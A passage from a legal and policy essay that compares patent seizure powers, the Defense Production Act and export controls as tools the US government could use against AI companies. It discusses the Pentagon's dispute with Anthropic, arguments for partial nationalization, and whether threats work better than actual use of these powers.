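| **Export controls** | Nothing from the company, whose sales it restricts | The Commerce Department | A national security or foreign policy reason | Nobody | A district court, on limited grounds |

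The Canadian and German licences provide something similar to march-in, but in those cases the applicant started the process and a patent commissioner or a court made the decision.

Of the powers in the table, only the Defense Production Act could force an AI company to provide a working service. Section 1498 was enough for rubber tubes and tetracycline only because other manufacturers could make them.

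The patent powers also guarantee payment, though Hughes waited decades for it. A company that loses customers because of a designation or an export order has no similar right to compensation, but it has a better chance of stopping the government. Judge Lin ruled against the designation within weeks, whereas no court could have stopped the Army from buying Brook's filters.

Officials also have more discretion under the newer tools. An agency must notify the owner before it marches in, and hold a hearing if the facts are in dispute. Hegseth made the designation three days after meeting Amodei.

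### Should the government take control of AI companies?

Endrias and Rozenshtein described the government's treatment of Anthropic as "closer to the beginning of a partial nationalization of the AI industry". They meant this as criticism, but there is also a case for public control.

Part of that case is about security. If a few private companies hold models the military depends on, their executives can influence how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. A government could also guard model weights more closely than a company competing to release products. But a dispute over two contract terms is a weak reason to take over a whole company when competitors can do the same work. The argument would be much stronger if one company had a model nobody else could match.

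The other argument is that taxpayers helped to create the technology and should share in the returns. Commerce Secretary Lutnick made a similar argument about university patents. But private investors have paid for most of the work on today's leading models, so public money is a better reason for the government to negotiate shares or usage rights when it finances something new. The House bill on the Defense Production Act would limit the use of the Act for such equity investments.

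Opponents worry that investors would stop paying for new models if the government might take them. There is little direct evidence for this, as with march-in rights. The concern is more serious for AI than for a single drug patent because a leading AI company has to keep raising money for computers and its older models soon fall behind. Staff might also leave, which is partly why the seized model in jhallard's scenario becomes outdated so quickly.

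The fear of abuse is better supported. A federal judge has found that officials used a national security power to retaliate against an AI company for its opinions. The September ruling complicates that finding, but it didn't hold that officials may punish a company for criticising them. A government that owned the company would no longer need a designation to make it comply.

A full takeover would also need legal authority and a great deal of money. The Defense Production Act covers orders, financing and related matters, but none of its current titles plainly lets the president seize a company. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorized it. Even with a new law, the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay what the company was worth, which would be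 far more than a royalty on its patents.

Patent precedents play little part in this debate. Rozenshtein's analysis compares the threat to Anthropic with the rationing of metals and the dispute over Apple's iPhones, and never mentions Section 1498 or march-in rights. The people who connect intellectual property law with control of AI are mainly legal scholars. Musser uses the trade secret cases, especially *Monsanto*, to ask when the government would have to pay compensation for regulating AI, which makes those precedents a possible limit on the government. Durrani's defence of the government's patent powers is mainly about satellites. Neither proposes using Section 1498 to take over an AI company, which is sensible because it covers so little of a model.

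### Do threats matter more than use?

Rozenshtein suggested in February that Hegseth did not need to win in court, because a credible threat might be enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. Baker makes the same point about the Act in general. The history of patent powers supports this point to some extent, but less than people often assume.

The ciprofloxacin episode is the best example, although the threat to Bayer's patent was only one of several likely reasons for the price cut. The Commerce Department's letter to Harvard has had no comparable result.

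The differences between the two threats probably mattered. The health secretary wanted a lower price for one drug, which generic manufacturers said they could make. Lutnick's letter didn't identify a product that anyone else was waiting to make, so Harvard could respond with paperwork and wait.

Anthropic's case looked more like Bayer's, with a specific demand, a deadline and competitors ready to replace the company. The threat still failed. Bayer only had to accept less money, whereas Anthropic would have had to give up limits it had publicly defended on safety grounds. The government also weakened its threat by saying it might ban the product it was proposing to make Anthropic provide.

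In 2026 the government changed more by using its powers than by threatening to use them. The designation is removing Claude from military systems, and the export order kept two models off the market. Other AI companies had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms before Hegseth threatened Anthropic, so their agreement isn't evidence that his threat worked. But a company negotiating with the Pentagon now has seen what happened to Anthropic and may concede more because of it.
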